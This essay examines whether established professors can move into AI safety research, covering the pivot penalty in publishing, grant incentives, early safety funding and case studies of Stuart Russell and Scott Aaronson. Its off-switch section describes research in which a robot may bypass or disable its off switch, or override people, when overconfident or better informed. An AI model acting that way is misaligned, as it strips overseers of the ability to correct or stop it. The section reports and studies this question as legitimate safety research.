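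The penalty appears in 93.5% of the 153 scientific fields with enough papers to test, and in 91% of patent classes. Patents far from their inventors' earlier work also add less to the stock market value of the companies that own them. The penalty has grown over time in 88% of scientific fields and 76% of patent classes, so scientists who changed fields successfully in the past may have had an easier time than those who try it now.

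Papers far from an author's earlier work are also harder to publish. Hill and colleagues followed 1.07 million preprints (papers posted online before peer review) from 2015 to 2018. Nearly all of those with the smallest pivots were published within five years, but only two-thirds of those with the largest were. Counting the unpublished papers would reduce a 2.2% hit rate to about 1.5%. Hill and colleagues describe this as a fall of two-thirds, but their formula gives one-third.

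### Career stage, teams and grants

Among the 2010 papers, the penalty becomes 1.6% steeper with each year since the author's first publication. Hill and colleagues call this small, but over 30 years it makes the penalty about 50% larger. Experienced scientists lose more by moving because they do better than beginners when they stay close to their earlier work, where the fitted hit rate rises from about 10% for a beginner to 13% after 30 years. When they move far from that work, to a pivot of 1, the rate is just under 4% for both groups.

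A stricter comparison suggests the opposite. It compares each author's papers with one another and includes only people who had published exactly five papers in the previous three years. The penalty for going from a pivot of 0 to 1 is 3.1 percentage points for people at least ten years into their careers and 5.0 points for those in their first three years, but the margins of error are wide enough that the difference could be chance. The penalty seems to exist at every career stage, and it is unclear where it is largest.

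Two other studies suggest that experience helps. *Scientific rewards for biomedical specialization are large and persistent* (2022) found that biomedical researchers' papers drew about a quarter more citations when they specialised more, but that this advantage shrank over a career. *Increasing trend of scientists to switch between topics* (2019) found that highly productive scientists switch topics less than average in their first 12 years and more than average later. This does not mean that switching made the more experienced scientists productive, because a professor with a large group can publish a lot and cover many topics at once.

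Papers with larger teams or new co-authors tend to have higher impact, but Hill and colleagues found the penalty for changing fields in large and small teams, with and without new co-authors. They also found it whether or not a paper acknowledged a grant, although papers with large pivots were much less likely to acknowledge one. Recruiting a collaborator from AI safety may well help professors write better papers, but these averages give little reason to expect the penalty to disappear.

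### Possible explanations

People who make large pivots may be less successful to begin with. In a sample of papers from 2005 to 2010, comparing each author only with themselves reduced the penalty from 7.5 to 4.1 percentage points, so nearly half of the raw penalty reflects differences between people. The smaller figure is more relevant to a professor deciding whether to move.

Another possible explanation is that readers in the new field do not know the author. To test this, Hill and colleagues compared papers by the same author in the same journal, which should reach similar readers. The penalty fell by another quarter, to 3.1 points. Unusual combinations of sources explain even less of the penalty, which hardly changed when the team allowed for them. The penalty also does not seem to come from databases that merge two people with the same name. The team checked 158 papers by ten authors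 with very large pivots against the authors' own records and confirmed 96% of them.

People may also change field because their old work is going badly. So Hill and colleagues studied scientists who had cited a paper at least twice before its journal retracted it, and compared them with similar scientists who had cited other papers from the same journal and year. Relative to the comparison group, those who had cited the retracted paper made larger pivots after the retraction, by 0.037 on average, and their hit rate fell by 0.7 percentage points. Psychologists who had built on findings that failed to replicate showed the same pattern on a smaller scale.

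These scientists did not choose the shock, so the penalty is unlikely to arise only because struggling researchers are the ones who change fields. But a retraction could make readers doubt other work on the same subject, which would lower the scientists' impact even if they had not changed fields.

The remaining explanations are harder to separate. A newcomer may know less, have fewer contacts or get less attention for equally good work. *The Costs of Early-career Disciplinary Pivots* (Xiang, David and colleagues, 2026) analysed 171,347 applications for doctoral places at a large American university, from people with almost no reputation or contacts to lose. Applicants who changed subject were 0.8 percentage points less likely to get in, against an average admission rate of 15%. Those who enrolled took longer to graduate, and their papers were not cited more often.

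This suggests that changing fields is difficult partly because newcomers lack training. Contacts may also matter. A recommendation from someone who publishes in the new subject seemed to remove about three-quarters of the admission penalty, although the effect was not statistically significant on the main measure. A co-author who already works on AI safety might help a professor in a similar way, but nobody seems to have tested this.

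### The COVID-19 comparison

The pandemic resembles AI safety more than a retraction does, because it drew scientists toward a new problem. Hill and colleagues identified about 95,500 papers on COVID-19 from 2020. Their authors had moved very different distances from their earlier work. A researcher who had modelled urban crime and then wrote about forecasting the virus's spread had a pivot of 0.95. One who moved from HIV and influenza vaccines to a COVID-19 vaccine had a pivot of 0.51, and one who already studied coronaviruses had a pivot of 0.18.

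The papers were too new to have gathered many citations, so the team judged each one by the share of its journal's papers from 2000 to 2019 that had become hits. COVID-19 papers did better by this measure than other papers whose authors had moved equally far from their earlier work. But among COVID-19 papers, those whose authors had moved furthest still did worse. Demand for the subject made up for only some of the penalty.

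Among COVID-19 papers, the penalty appeared in only 59.5% of the 111 fields with at least 20 such papers, compared with 89.5% of fields for other research that year. Some of this gap is probably noise, because 20 papers are too few to show a pattern reliably. Demand may also have been strong enough in some fields to cancel the penalty.

In more than 80% of fields, researchers who wrote about COVID-19 had longer careers and more highly cited earlier work than those who did not. Their teams were about 28% larger than usual. Established scientists can evidently move quickly when a problem seems urgent and their colleagues are moving too. But a scientist who wrote one paper on the pandemic could return to their old topic the following year.

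### Machine learning after 2012

Machine learning research changed direction after 2012, when a neural network called AlexNet recognised images far better than earlier programs. Deep learning, which uses large many-layered networks, soon displaced older statistical methods. *Persistence Paradox in Dynamic Science* (Bao, Lu and Li, 2025) followed 5,359 researchers who had published at ICML or NeurIPS, two leading machine learning conferences, in the decade before AlexNet. It compared the text of each researcher's new papers with that of their older ones, on a scale from 0 to 100.

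After 2012, when a researcher's papers were 10 points less similar to their earlier work, they ranked about 1.8 percentile points higher in citations among papers at the same conference that year. But the researcher also published about 0.28 fewer papers a year at the two conferences. The citation gain was close to zero until 2015 and then grew, so researchers who changed direction early were publishing less some years before they saw a benefit.

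The evidence that changing fields increases citations is weaker than the evidence that it reduces output. When Bao and colleagues matched 926 pairs of similar researchers, those who had moved less published 0.84 more papers a year. Those who had moved more had a citation advantage of about one percentile point, which could have been chance. The team found that researchers who dropped out did not explain the result, but the data include only papers that the two conferences accepted, so rejected papers on new topics are missing.

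Researchers who had published the most were the slowest to move. *Stronger artificial intelligence breakthroughs hasten their own exhaustion* found a related pattern among computer scientists in general. Moves into AI were most common among those of intermediate academic age and standing.

These researchers changed their methods but kept the same conferences and many of the same readers, which is probably part of why the results differ from those of Hill and colleagues. The pivot penalty is therefore a better guide for the complexity theorist, who has to win over a new audience, than for a machine learning professor who takes up safety.

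### Whether demand offsets the penalty in AI safety

Silva and Oduro found that AI safety has grown quickly. *Still a drop in the bucket*, an analysis by Georgetown University's Emerging Technology Observatory, found that AI safety papers receive 28 citations on average, compared with 16 for other AI research.

A rough calculation suggests that safety's popularity could make up for a moderate move into the field, but not for a complete break from earlier work. It assumes that newcomers benefit from that popularity as much as everyone else, and that the pivot penalty is as large in AI as in science generally. An AI researcher who stayed close to earlier work could then expect about 21 citations for a paper (1.3 × 16), while a safety paper at the greatest distance could expect about 13 (0.45 × 28). If citations fall in a straight line with distance, the two choices break even at a pivot of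 about 0.65.

However, newcomers may not benefit equally. A few famous papers by longtime safety researchers could account for much of the average of 28 citations. ETO's *AI safety* breaks citations down by institution (safety papers average 90 at Carnegie Mellon and 71 at Stanford) but not by authors' previous field. Citation data for alignment papers by people from other fields are hard to find. A useful study would test whether newcomers' safety papers draw fewer citations than others from the same year and conference, much as Hill and colleagues tested whether COVID-19 papers further from their authors' earlier work drew fewer.

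### How AI safety researchers publish

Much AI safety research never appears in a journal. Safety researchers, like others in machine learning, usually post preprints, which many readers see long before a conference accepts the paper. Companies publish some findings as blog posts, and other researchers write mainly for the online forum LessWrong or its more selective offshoot, the AI Alignment Forum. According to Transformer, David Krueger has listed the reasons that safety researchers outside universities give for avoiding machine learning conferences: they already work with everyone they want to talk to, they do not know how to write conference papers, and they are too busy.

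These habits can make a professor's work hard to see in publication records. The database that Hill and colleagues used covers journals, conference proceedings, books and preprints, so it would miss a forum post and any citations the post makes to other people's work. If a professor publishes an idea on a forum and other researchers discuss it there, the professor's record may still show no output for that year. A preprint that never reaches a journal looks like a failure in the database, even if its author never submitted it anywhere.

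How much this matters depends on the department. Most of the safety papers that Silva and Oduro counted appeared at four machine learning venues. That suits computer scientists, who treat conference papers as formal publications. A mathematician may have more trouble, because colleagues who judge one another by journal articles may not know what acceptance at NeurIPS is worth.

Working with a company brings a different risk, because a professor could spend two years there and return to the university with good work that nobody outside the company has read. A former OpenAI employee told Transformer that policy, communications and legal staff closely reviewed papers before publication, and that most comments from outside the research team concerned how a paper would look. Researchers avoided projects that they did not expect to pass this review.

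Some safety researchers also overlook existing academic work. Researchers in language processing complain that newcomers to interpretability pay little attention to mainstream academic venues and reinvent existing methods. A professor from that field may have earlier papers that are directly relevant to AI safety but that safety researchers rarely cite.

A professor can reach both audiences by posting a result online immediately and submitting it to a conference later, but writing a full paper takes time. Jacob Hilton, who runs the non-profit Alignment Research Center, told Transformer that people who expect human-level AI within two years may feel they can't spend time writing. Professors who share that view but need grants will still have to write the papers.

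## Grants for AI safety and whether funding moves scientists

Most professors need grants to run a research group, so a funder who wants more AI safety research can offer money for it. The offer might persuade professors to change topic, or it might mainly attract people who already work on related topics. The best evidence comes from biomedical science, where economists have compared scientists who won particular grants with similar scientists who did not.

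### How much money it takes to change a topic

The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the US government's main funder of medical research, often lets scientists propose their own projects. It also issues targeted calls, which set aside money for a narrow topic such as therapy for opioid abuse or brain tumours in children. In *The Elasticity of Science*, Myers (2020) used these calls to estimate how much money it takes to draw scientists away from their usual topics.

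Myers first measured how similar each call was to each scientist's earlier papers. For two documents **a** and **b**, the similarity is

similarity(**a**, **b**) = Σ w(**a**, j) × w(**b**, j)

where the sum runs over all topics j. A topic's weight in a document, w, rises with how often the document mentions it and falls with how common the topic is in the whole literature, in proportion to 1/√f, where f is the topic's frequency. Both weights contain that factor. If two documents share a rare topic and another that is 100 times more common, and mention both equally often, the rare one adds about 100 times as much to the score. A call and a paper that both discuss the Zika virus are therefore more similar than a call and a paper that both discuss mice.

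He then modelled how scientists decide whether to apply to a call. In his model, they weigh the money on offer and the likely number of rivals against the effort of working on a less familiar topic. If they apply to calls further from their usual work only when those calls offer more, the extra amount shows how much money it takes to offset that effort.

Moving scientists one standard deviation further from their earlier work takes about four times as much expected funding (the size of a grant multiplied by the chance of winning it). A hypothetical scientist with a 20% chance of winning $500,000 has expected funding of $100,000. To make the more distant topic equally attractive, the funder would have to offer $2 million at the same odds. An early abstract of the study, in Marginal Revolution's *The elasticity of science* (2018), put the extra cost at $1 million a year.

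One standard deviation is a small change in topic. Myers gives the example of a researcher who has just tested a Zika vaccine in rhesus monkeys. A dengue vaccine trial in the same species would be an unusually close next project, and a DNA vaccine against a monkey relative of HIV would be about average. The estimate implies that the researcher would find the two equally attractive if the DNA vaccine project offered four times the expected funding of the dengue trial. A complexity theorist who takes up alignment makes a much larger change than either project would require.

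In *Scientist led or mission oriented*, Myers (2019) estimates that it takes about $4 million to get a scientist to change their work by 30%, much more than any common NIH grant pays. He also says that changes of this size are common, so many of them presumably happen for reasons other than money, such as curiosity or an unexpected result.

Whether scientists apply for a grant also depends far more on how closely the call matches their existing work than on how much money it offers. *Nudging science in new directions* (American Economic Association, 2020) reports that being in the top 1% for similarity to a call has roughly 100 times as large an effect on applications as being at the 80th percentile. More generous calls attracted more applicants, but the difference was much smaller.

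Some of the barriers to changing research direction that Myers describes are lower in AI safety. A single piece of biomedical equipment often costs more than $100,000, while a mathematician moving into AI safety may need no new equipment. Other barriers, including specialised knowledge, personal taste and the influence of colleagues, apply more closely to AI safety.

NIH also did not choose the topics of its calls at random, which could make the estimate too high or too low. NIH staff told Myers that they used calls to fund topics where the agency had no active grants. Scientists may have avoided those topics because they found them unattractive, in which case the estimate overstates the cost of moving scientists to an ordinary topic. Congress also asks for research on particular diseases, often after lobbying, and the diseases with the most active lobbies tend to offer good scientific opportunities,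 which would make the estimate too low. AI safety probably resembled one of the neglected topics in 2015. It has since become popular, so drawing scientists in should now cost less.

A safety funder can also look for the few scientists who would find it easy to move into AI safety, either because their methods carry over or because they already worry about AI, rather than try to move the average scientist. For these few, the grant may only have to cover the costs of work they want to do.

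### What scientists study after they apply

Myers also checked whether winning a targeted grant changed what scientists published. The winners may have been better scientists, so he compared applicants with equally good proposals whose chances of winning differed because of unrelated limits on NIH budgets. Winners published more than losers, and their papers were closer to the aims of the call. Both differences faded after four to five years.

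This suggests that one grant is unlikely to permanently redirect a research group. A professor might hire two students for a safety project, see them graduate, and return to the old topic when the money runs out. The research may still be worth paying for. Myers estimates that targeted grants attract more productive scientists, which may more than offset the grants' extra cost.

A Swedish study gives less reason to think that winning a grant changes what scientists study. *Research grant funding as a device for directing scientific attention* (Mancuso and Broström, 2023) compares the text of 21 targeted calls by the Swedish Foundation for Strategic Research between 2011 and 2018 with the papers of winners, rejected applicants and similar scientists in the same fields who had not applied. Applicants moved toward the topic of the call more than non-applicants did. But winners moved no faster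 than rejected applicants, and differences in how much people published did not explain this.

Applying for a grant may change researchers' plans even if they don't win it. Applicants have to read about the topic, find partners and think of a project. Those who fail may look for money elsewhere or do a smaller version of the work. A Swiss study of 775 applicants, which Mancuso and Broström summarise, gives this some support. Researchers who had applied for a grant for interdisciplinary work later published more than comparable researchers who had not, whether or not they won.

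Alternatively, the applicants may already have been moving toward the topic. Matching them with non-applicants who had similar publications cannot rule this out, because past papers do not show what a scientist plans to study next. If applying itself changes people's research, a safety funder's call for proposals can influence far more people than it funds, but if applicants were already changing direction, the call may have changed very little.

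Mancuso and Broström also summarise a French study comparing themed grants with grants open to any topic. Researchers with themed grants produced papers with less impact but widened their circle of co-authors more. New co-authors are useful to a professor entering AI safety, who may know few people in the field, so citations alone may understate what themed grants achieve.

### Grants that tolerate failure

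In 1980, Mario Capecchi, a scientist at the University of Utah, asked the NIH to fund three projects. The reviewers liked the two that built on his earlier work and advised him to drop the third, a plan to alter chosen genes in mammalian cells. He got the grant and put almost all his effort into the third project. It succeeded within four years, and he later shared a Nobel prize for the work. Capecchi wrote afterwards that his NIH funding would have stopped abruptly if he hadn't obtained strong data in time.

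*Incentives and Creativity* (Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso, 2009) tested whether scientists take more such risks when funders tolerate failure, as Manso's model predicts. It compared the usual NIH grant with support from the Howard Hughes Medical Institute (HHMI), a non-profit that funds biomedical scientists at their own universities.

| | Usual NIH grant | HHMI appointment |
|---|---|---|
| What the money supports | A project with set aims | A person, who may change projects |
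| Length | Three to five years | Usually five years, typically renewed at least once |
| Evidence for renewal | A full list of achievements | Five papers, a short plan and an oral defence |
| After a failed renewal | Funding ends | Two more years of funding while the scientist looks for other sources |

HHMI tolerated early failure in practice. It ended 15.5% of appointments at the first review, and a scientist's achievements made no clear difference to the result. At the second review, it ended 28.3% of the remaining appointments, and achievements mattered much more. This is close to the contract in Manso's model, which tolerates early failure and rewards later success.

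The study followed 73 scientists whom HHMI appointed between 1993 and 1995. Azoulay and colleagues had no list of runners-up, so they compared the appointees with 393 scientists who had won prestigious prizes at the start of their careers and still depended largely on NIH grants. They then removed people with no good match in the other group, which left 69 HHMI scientists and 348 prize winners.

To make the groups more alike, Azoulay and colleagues estimated each person's chance of an HHMI appointment, p, from characteristics such as gender, type of laboratory, career age, NIH funding and highly cited papers. They weighted each prize winner in proportion to p/(1 − p), so one with an estimated chance of 50% counted four times as much as one with a chance of 20%. They then compared how much each group's output changed from before the appointments, so that lasting differences between people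 would not affect the result.

By this comparison, HHMI scientists published 39% more papers than they otherwise would have, with 55% more among the 5% most cited and nearly twice as many among the top 1%. They also had more failures. Compared with the prize winners, they published 35% more papers that were cited less than their own least-cited paper from before the appointment. If HHMI had merely picked rising stars, we would expect more successes but not more failures.

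The change in topic was modest. HHMI scientists' keywords from before and after appointment overlapped about 10% less than the prize winners' did. Their keywords were also newer to science, and a wider range of journals cited their work. So even generous, long-term funding led scientists to broaden their research more than to replace it. Of the eight current and former HHMI scientists the team interviewed, some had waited for their first renewal before branching out, while others had quickly taken up a new disease or laboratory animal.

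The two groups had similar output for three years after appointment, and the HHMI scientists pulled ahead only after four or five. This fits the earlier example, in which a professor needs five years to learn a new subject. A three-year AI safety grant could end before the professor does their best work on the subject.

However, HHMI did not choose its scientists at random. Its judges may have recognised people who were about to take bold steps anyway, and no statistical adjustment can fully rule that out. HHMI scientists also had larger budgets, and they published no more papers per dollar than scientists on NIH grants. Talented students who like risky work may have preferred HHMI laboratories. It is therefore hard to say how much of the benefit came from tolerance of failure and how much from money and good students.

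All the scientists were also exceptionally accomplished, and most of the HHMI group were close to their tenure decision when appointed, so the results may not hold for an ordinary professor or one who has had tenure for twenty years. But they suggest that patient funding can keep a research group together during a slow start, which tenure cannot do.

### The first grants for AI safety

Organised funding for academic research on AI safety began in 2015. After a conference in Puerto Rico that January, Elon Musk promised $10 million to the Future of Life Institute. The institute received nearly 300 applications and chose 37 teams to share about $7 million (Kumar, 2015, *New International Grants Program Jump-Starts Research to Ensure AI Remains Beneficial*). About $6 million of this came from Musk's donation, and the other $1,186,000 came from Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker now called Coefficient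 Giving. Open Philanthropy considered the round the first set of grants explicitly meant for mainstream academic work on AI safety.

A year later, Open Philanthropy paid to launch Stuart Russell's Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley. Its *UC Berkeley Center for Human-Compatible AI (2016)* (2016) sets out the terms of the grant and the reasons for it. Good Ventures, a foundation that helped create Open Philanthropy, reported two further grants to the centre in *UC Berkeley — Center for Human-Compatible AI (2019)* (2019) and *UC Berkeley — Center for Human-Compatible Artificial Intelligence (2021)* (2021).

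| Year | Funder | Sum | Who could receive it | Awards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 | Future of Life Institute, with money from Musk and Open Philanthropy | About $7 million, for up to three years | Individuals, small teams and new centres for policy and forecasting | 37 |
| 2016 | Open Philanthropy | $5,555,550 over five years | Russell's centre | 1 |
| 2019 | Open Philanthropy | $200,000 over two years | Russell's centre, for graduate students and postdoctoral researchers | 1 |
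| 2021 | Open Philanthropy | $11,955,246 over five years | Russell's centre, for research and student training | 1 |

The 2015 grants ended long ago, and the five-year 2021 grant ended around the start of 2026. Professors have also been able to seek money from governments, companies and other foundations. Later programmes include the US National Science Foundation's Safe Learning-Enabled Systems, OpenAI's Superalignment Fast Grants, the UK Advanced Research and Invention Agency's Safeguarded AI, the UK AI Security Institute's Alignment Project and Schmidt Sciences' grants.

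The Future of Life Institute's 2015 round paid for separate projects and asked for an update every year. Open Philanthropy's founding grant to the Berkeley centre lasted five years and named topics that the centre "may" study, including how a machine could learn from text and video what people value. This grant was closer to HHMI's approach because it supported a person and a broad subject, but Azoulay and colleagues' results cannot show whether it worked equally well.

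### Whom the money reached

Several recipients in 2015 were prominent in AI. Tom Dietterich was president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), the main American society in the field, and Manuela Veloso of Carnegie Mellon was a past president. Francesca Rossi led the International Joint Conference on Artificial Intelligence. Receiving a grant doesn't show that these established researchers changed the direction of their work.

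Dietterich's grant was for a method to let a learning system detect when it was failing in a new situation. He presented this as the next step in AI's long study of uncertainty. Early researchers worked on problems such as chess, where the program has complete information about its world. From the 1980s, they used probability to handle possibilities that the designer had listed in advance. The new project would deal with things the designer hadn't thought of. This safety question seems to have grown out of an existing line of research. Moving to it should therefore cost much less than the moves that Myers estimated would cost millions of dollars.

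Other recipients already worked on AI risk. Benja Fallenstein belonged to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that studies how to keep very capable AI systems under control. Among those with different expertise, Michael Webb of Stanford planned to study the economic effects of AI, and Heather Roff planned to study human control of autonomous weapons. Determining how many of the 37 were new to the subject would require comparing each team's earlier papers with its proposal.

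The money for the Berkeley centre came after Russell had turned to safety. Open Philanthropy wrote that he seemed more focused on reducing the risks of advanced AI than any comparably senior mainstream academic it knew of. He also had about $340,000 from the Future of Life Institute. The centre's grant is therefore poor evidence that money changed his mind. It probably changed what he could do, because he did not plan to announce a centre without substantial new funding.

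The grant also named seven other professors as co-investigators or collaborators:

- Pieter Abbeel, Anca Dragan and Tom Griffiths at Berkeley
- Bart Selman and Joseph Halpern at Cornell
- Michael Wellman and Satinder Singh Baveja at Michigan

Five of the seven were full professors, while Abbeel was an associate professor and Dragan an assistant professor. Griffiths worked on psychology and cognitive science, and the others on computer science. Open Philanthropy hoped the centre would let people already committed to safety spend more time on it and help others explore the subject. A professor on the list could belong to either group, or could have lent their name and done little, so the list is at most a starting point for finding senior academics who moved into safety research.

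The approximately 260 teams that applied in 2015 and won nothing could be more informative. If their later papers moved toward safety as much as the winners' did, that would match the Swedish result. But Open Philanthropy says it cannot share the rejected proposals, so an outside researcher would not know which teams to track.

### What a grant buys a professor

Most of a research grant usually pays for people. A professor can use it to admit a doctoral student who wants to work on safety, or to hire a postdoctoral researcher who already knows the field and can teach the rest of the group. It can also pay for computing or, if the funder and the university allow it, for someone else to teach the professor's course for a term. The time this frees may be especially useful to a senior academic who has to read a new literature.

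The 2015 awards were small. The 37 teams shared $7 million, an average of about $190,000 each, or $63,000 a year if spread over three years. The typical NIH grant was worth $225,000 a year in 2007, before payments for university overheads. If a doctoral student costs a grant $80,000 a year in pay, tuition and benefits, the average 2015 award could have supported one student for a little over two years, far less than a doctorate takes.

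Some features of the round discouraged applicants. Finalists heard that requests for less than $100,000 were more likely to succeed, which pushed budgets down. The grants also capped overheads (the share a university takes for buildings and administration) at 15%, and some applicants did not know whether they had to negotiate this with their universities. Several told Open Philanthropy that they were considering withdrawing because the proposals were long and the sums modest.

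Those applicants stayed in, but some strong proposals from leading institutions did not. Open Philanthropy thought the small budgets may have been one reason, and that they may also help explain why the winning projects included little on deep learning, then one of the most active areas of AI. A small grant is much more useful to a theorist who needs one student and little equipment than to a professor whose group trains large models and who may have better offers from other funders.

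Timing rules also affected which projects could win. Musk's money had to go out evenly over three years, at $2 million a year, so funding any one- or two-year projects made it hard to spend the full amount. Many applicants agreed to lengthen their projects when the organisers suggested it, and Open Philanthropy's contribution made it easier to fund shorter ones.

The Berkeley centre had much more to spend. Its founding grant averaged $1.1 million a year, although Russell thought the centre could use $1.5 million to $2 million in its first year and eventually about $7 million a year. He also had a promise of about $1.5 million over ten years from the Leverhulme Trust, a British charity, and $280,000 from an American defence agency. The founding grant's 2021 renewal averaged $2.4 million a year.

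Open Philanthropy also thought that long-term support would help Russell recruit. A student choosing a supervisor has good reason to care whether the money will last for a whole doctorate. For recruiting, five years of guaranteed funding may therefore be worth more to a professor than a larger sum over two years.

### Dependence on a few funders

Critics of AI safety funding often say that a few like-minded donors decide which questions researchers study. Early grants show how this could happen. When Open Philanthropy decided to fund Russell's centre, it knew of no other funder likely to provide substantial money soon. Russell had applied to the National Science Foundation for $7 million to $10 million over ten years, but the decision was months away and competition was severe.

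Some organisations and people also had more than one role. Open Philanthropy helped pay for the Future of Life Institute's round, read applications and attended the meeting where the winners were chosen. Dario Amodei, who now runs the AI company Anthropic, helped Open Philanthropy review the first applications as a technical adviser. None of this was hidden, and few people may have been qualified to help in such a new field. But an applicant whose approach did not appeal to this group had few other funders to turn to.

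Open Philanthropy replied that it wanted variety. It said nobody could be confident about which research would matter in such a young field, and it hoped that people from different backgrounds would try different approaches. It named a few favourite topics, including transparency and robustness to unfamiliar conditions, but said it had low confidence in them. It also thought the panel had judged proposals on quality, without unduly favouring either mainstream academics or established safety researchers.

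The winners partly support this, since they included projects on economics, weapons policy and several approaches to learning human values. But every project had to fit the funders' idea of what makes AI "robust and beneficial". Even if the panel chose fairly among the proposals, the wording of the call may have discouraged other people from applying. The rejected proposals would help show whether this happened.

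Open Philanthropy also acknowledged that organisations that ask a funder for money often advise it on what to support, which gives them a reason to present their own projects favourably. During the 2015 round, it felt that the Future of Life Institute had not always drawn enough attention to problems, and that there were significantly fewer very strong proposals than the institute's estimate had suggested. This conflict of interest existed even though the two organisations shared an aim.

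The later government and company programmes give professors more choice, but a professor whose group depends on one donor is still at serious risk if that donor changes priorities. Companies that pay for safety research also have an interest in its results. Having more funders protects researchers best when the funders disagree about what is worth studying, since donors with the same advisers may all withdraw from a topic at once.

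### Relabelled work

Another criticism is that calls for safety research reward professors who describe their existing work in new terms. Myers's results make this likely. If scientists mostly apply to calls that resemble their earlier work, many applicants for a safety grant will already have a project that nearly fits, and the easiest way to make it fit is to rewrite the introduction.

It is rarely possible to tell from a project's topic whether the grant changed the scientist's research. Veloso's grant was for making AI systems explain their decisions to people. Such explanations could help prevent accidents, but they are also useful in ordinary products and robotics research, so the topic doesn't show whether her plans had changed.

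Open Philanthropy accepted part of this criticism. It thought that some of the winning projects would fairly likely have found money elsewhere, but that it was not clear most would have. This did not worry it much, because it also wanted the first round as a whole to succeed. Good applicants who were turned down might have lost interest in safety, and a well-run competition could show academics that the subject was respectable.

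Funding relabelled work to improve AI safety's reputation was reasonable in a first round of grants, when almost any serious academic attention was new. The case is weaker now that the field has grown, because another such grant does less for its reputation and may displace a new project. Funding work that already bears on safety can still be sensible. A professor whose research on how AI systems handle unfamiliar situations is directly useful need not change topic to deserve a grant, and the money may let them do twice as much of that research. The grant is wasted if they would have done the same work at the same pace without it.

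Funders could reduce the temptation to relabel existing work by paying scientists to change topic. Myers knew of no grant meant simply to let scientists change their laboratory's focus. Funders almost always expect research and papers in return, which favors people who can produce them immediately. A grant for changing topic might pay for a year without teaching and a postdoctoral researcher from the new field, and require no publications until the third year.

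Such a grant would be easy to abuse, because a professor who is learning slowly looks much like one who is doing nothing. HHMI dealt with this by choosing people with outstanding records, forgiving a slow first term and judging the second more strictly. The same approach could suit established professors, who have long records. It would be harder to use for less distinguished professors, and Azoulay and colleagues caution that nobody knows how easily a programme like HHMI's could expand, or at what cost.

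## Professors who brought their methods with them

Scientists mostly apply for grants to do research similar to their earlier work, and several professors who turned to AI safety likewise kept their methods. Stuart Russell, Scott Aaronson, Roger Grosse and Daniel Murfet each worked on safety problems that their existing methods could handle. This helped them get results quickly, but it may also have led them to problems that suit their methods well but do less to address the danger.

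### Stuart Russell and the off switch

Russell spent much of his career on rational decision-making, the theory of how a machine should choose between actions when the outcomes are uncertain. In the late 1990s he helped found inverse reinforcement learning. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a programmer sets a reward and the program finds behaviour that earns it. The inverse version infers from behaviour which reward would explain it. If a commuter always takes the slower road along the river, a program might infer that she values the view more than ten minutes of her time.

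Both subjects bear on a basic difficulty in alignment, that people cannot write down everything they want. Russell and his colleagues at Berkeley combined them in the assistance game, a mathematical model in which a person and a machine share one payoff. The payoff is whatever is good for the person, which only the person knows, so the machine has to learn it from what the person does.

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016), which Russell co-wrote, applied this idea to turning a machine off. Russell argued that almost any goal gives a machine a reason to keep running, because "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead". He was replying to people who had argued that a machine would resist being turned off only if someone programmed it to value its own survival.

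The robot in the game can act at once and bypass the off switch, turn itself off, or propose the action and wait for a person to allow it or press the switch.

Suppose the action is worth +10 to the person with probability 0.6 and −10 with probability 0.4, and the robot cannot tell which. Acting at once is worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2 on average, and switching off is worth 0. If the robot waits, a well-informed person will allow the action if it is good and veto it if it is bad, so waiting is worth 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6. So the robot does best by waiting and leaving the switch alone, even though the action is probably good.

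Waiting is therefore worth 4 more than the next best option. If U is the action's value to the person, the general formula for this gain is

gain = min{ E[U | U > 0] × P(U > 0), E[−U | U < 0] × P(U < 0) }

The first term compares waiting with switching off, and the second compares it with acting at once. In the example they are 6 and 4. The gain is never negative, because the person's decision supplies free information, which never makes a rational decision-maker worse off on average. The gain is positive whenever the action could turn out either good or bad.

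This improved on earlier work by Soares and colleagues, who had tried to adjust a machine's goals so that it would accept shutdown. At best, they could make it indifferent between disabling its off switch and turning itself off.

### When the off-switch result fails

The result depends on the person making good decisions. Suppose the person chooses correctly with probability q, whether the action is good or bad. In the example, waiting is worth 10q − 4. At q = 0.8 this is 4, more than the 2 from acting at once, but at q = 0.5 it is only 1. The two options are equal at q = 0.6, which is also the probability that the action is good. In general, when the stakes are equal on both sides, the robot should defer only if the person is more likely to be right than the robot's own best guess.

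A robot that is 99% sure of itself would therefore override anyone who is right less than 99% of the time. Sometimes people would want this. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, which should not offer the child an off switch. But if the robot is sure of itself and wrong, the same calculation leads it to ignore a person who could have prevented the harm. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) likewise finds that a robot has less reason to allow shutdown if it is too certain of what an irrational person wants.

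Designers can't solve this by making the robot as uncertain as possible, because a robot with no idea what people want is useless. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that uncertainty beyond what the evidence justifies lowers the value the robot produces, and that the loss is steeper when the robot has more actions to choose from.

In the basic game, the person is also the only source of information about what is good. If the robot could learn this elsewhere, it might do better to disable the switch and decide for itself. The game also assumes the person knows enough to judge the action. Garber, Subramani and colleagues, including Russell, dropped that assumption in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024) and found that a robot with information the person lacks sometimes does best to avoid shutdown, even if the person is perfectly rational. This is a serious limit, because people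 most need an off switch for systems that know more than they do.

Research on assistance games continues. In *AssistanceZero* (2025), Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, again including Russell, trained an assistant to help people build houses in Minecraft without telling it the design. The assistant reduced the number of actions people needed to finish a building. However, Minecraft has clear rules and a limited set of moves. Today's chatbots also contain no explicit list of possible human goals with a probability for each, so engineers can't simply add the assistance game's solution to them.

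### How Scott Aaronson came to AI safety

Aaronson had spent about 25 years studying the capabilities and limits of quantum computers. He had known about the argument that AI could destroy humanity since about 2005 but kept away from the subject because he could not see what anyone could usefully do. In *OpenAI!*, Aaronson writes that when readers of his blog asked what would persuade him to work on alignment, he replied that he would need a question, even a small one, that he had an unusual angle on and might be able to answer. He added that he had a terrible record of working on topics just because he felt he should.

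Jan Leike, who worked on alignment at OpenAI, saw the exchange and asked Aaronson whether he was serious. In June 2022 he began a one-year leave from the University of Texas at Austin, later extended to two. Aaronson worked mostly from home in Texas and kept 30% of his time for his quantum computing centre and students.

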